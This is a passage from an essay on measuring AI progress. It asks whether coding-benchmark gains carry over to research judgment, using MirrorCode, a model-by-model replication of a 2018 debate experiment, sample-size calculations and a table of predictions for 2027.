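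The models' success with such a complete specification suggests that the length of a project is in itself much less of an obstacle when an agent can keep checking its progress. It is weak evidence about projects with vague goals. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own tasks because the goal is precise and checkable, or because companies train models on similar work. Someone at METR wrote in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing set.

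Memorization could also inflate the scores, since most of the original programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and had failed at some they did seem to have memorized. Training on similar tasks is likely to become a bigger problem. *ProgramGym* (2026) offers environments for training agents to reproduce programs, so future scores may partly reflect practice at this kind of task.

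MirrorCode could also be extended to test design. After an agent has rebuilt a program, engineers who have never seen the code would add a feature to it, while others add the same feature to the original. If the agent's version takes twice as long to change, its design is probably worse, even if it passes every test. Researchers could track the ratio of the two times over several generations of models. The test would be expensive, and each program would need several added features because a single one might suit one design better.

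A simpler test is to keep two very different benchmarks secret and see whether scores on both rise together, which would suggest a general ability. On a podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggested using routine office work and video games. But he noted that a company might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the hidden benchmarks.

### Measuring progress before anything passes

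All these tests could miss progress if they record only success or failure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that models' judgment may be improving steadily even though people keep finding the results unusable. If each generation's research ideas are better but still not good enough to use, a researcher who rejects them all will see no progress until models suddenly seem able to do the work.

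The author illustrated this by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, a small neural network, the judge, has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both search ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each attempt met.

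GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 set up the digit recogniser correctly but made fundamental mistakes elsewhere, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. o1 built a proper search and debate in one of its three attempts. Code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player help the honest one. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models largely reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

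Almost all attempts before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the experiment, so by that measure alone the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements the attempts met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

The author also argues that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for a checker to tell apart. A training method like DeepSeek-R1's, which rewards answers for beating the average of their group, has nothing to reinforce if every answer scores zero. Once models wrote partly correct code, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to separate better attempts from worse ones. Some of today's judgment tasks may become trainable in the same way.

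The experiment shows that this can happen, but it used a task with a published solution. The author could therefore list the requirements, which nobody can do for a new research direction. Newer models may also have seen the paper and code based on it. Partial scores can mislead too, since one missing minus sign spoils the whole experiment.

Researchers could test whether benchmark gains carry over to real judgment tasks by having experts compare designs from old and new models without knowing which is which. The experts would pick the better of two designs even if both were unusable. Judging old and new designs together would also keep the experts' rising standards from hiding progress. If newer models win steadily more often, their judgment is improving, even if their designs aren't usable yet. If they win about half the time while their coding scores climb, the sceptics are right that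 the gains don't carry over to that kind of work.

### How many tasks a test needs

Most tests of judgment have been too small to measure how fast it improves. If a model succeeds at half of 10 tasks, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 percentage points. When two such models are compared, the standard error of the difference is 22 points.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For success rates near 50%, they need about

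2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 170

tasks for each model. If experts spend two hours grading each task, comparing two models takes 680 hours. On METR's curve, 15 points is roughly what one doubling of the time horizon adds to a success rate of 50%, so all this work would detect less than four months of progress at the recent rate.

A full year of progress is much easier to detect. It amounts to 3.3 doublings, which would raise a success rate of 27% to about 73%. Detecting that change would take about 15 tasks per model. It is harder to find out whether judgment improves half as fast as coding. If it did, and both started at 27%, after a year coding would be at 73% and judgment at 50%. Telling these apart would take about 65 tasks of each kind. An AI company could afford an annual test of that size, and METR probably could too.

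Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. In RExBench, Opus 4.5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet by 8 points. If the models had attempted different tasks, the standard error of that difference would be about 16 points. Comparing them task by task reduces it to about 6, because the same tasks tended to be hard for both. Getting that precision with separate sets would take about eight times as many tasks. The reduction would be smaller if each model attempted each task once instead of five times. Even with the same tasks, more than half of Opus 4.5's net gain came from a single task, so a different choice of 12 tasks could easily have given a different result.

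### Predictions for 2027

Both sides expect MirrorCode scores and METR's coding horizons to keep rising, so further gains on them can't settle the argument, but the outcomes below would. The starting point for Epoch AI's work tasks comes from Hong, and the one for evaluation design comes from METR's own tests. The thresholds are rough, but fixing them in advance would make it harder for either side to explain away the result.

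| Test | Latest result | If gains carry over | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon with feedback, divided by horizon without | Not yet measured | Ratio roughly unchanged after a year | Ratio about three times as large |
| Fresh citation questions like those in Proof of Time | No trend yet | Newer models clearly beat older ones | Newer models do no better |
| Tasteful solutions as a share of basic ones on Senior SWE-Bench | 63% for Claude Fable 5 | Above 80% | Still about 60% |
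| Epoch AI's work tasks, without removing those that models pass | No model meets the employee standard on any task | A model meets it on at least a third | Models meet it on one task at most |
| AI-designed evaluations at METR | None useful | METR uses several | METR still uses none |
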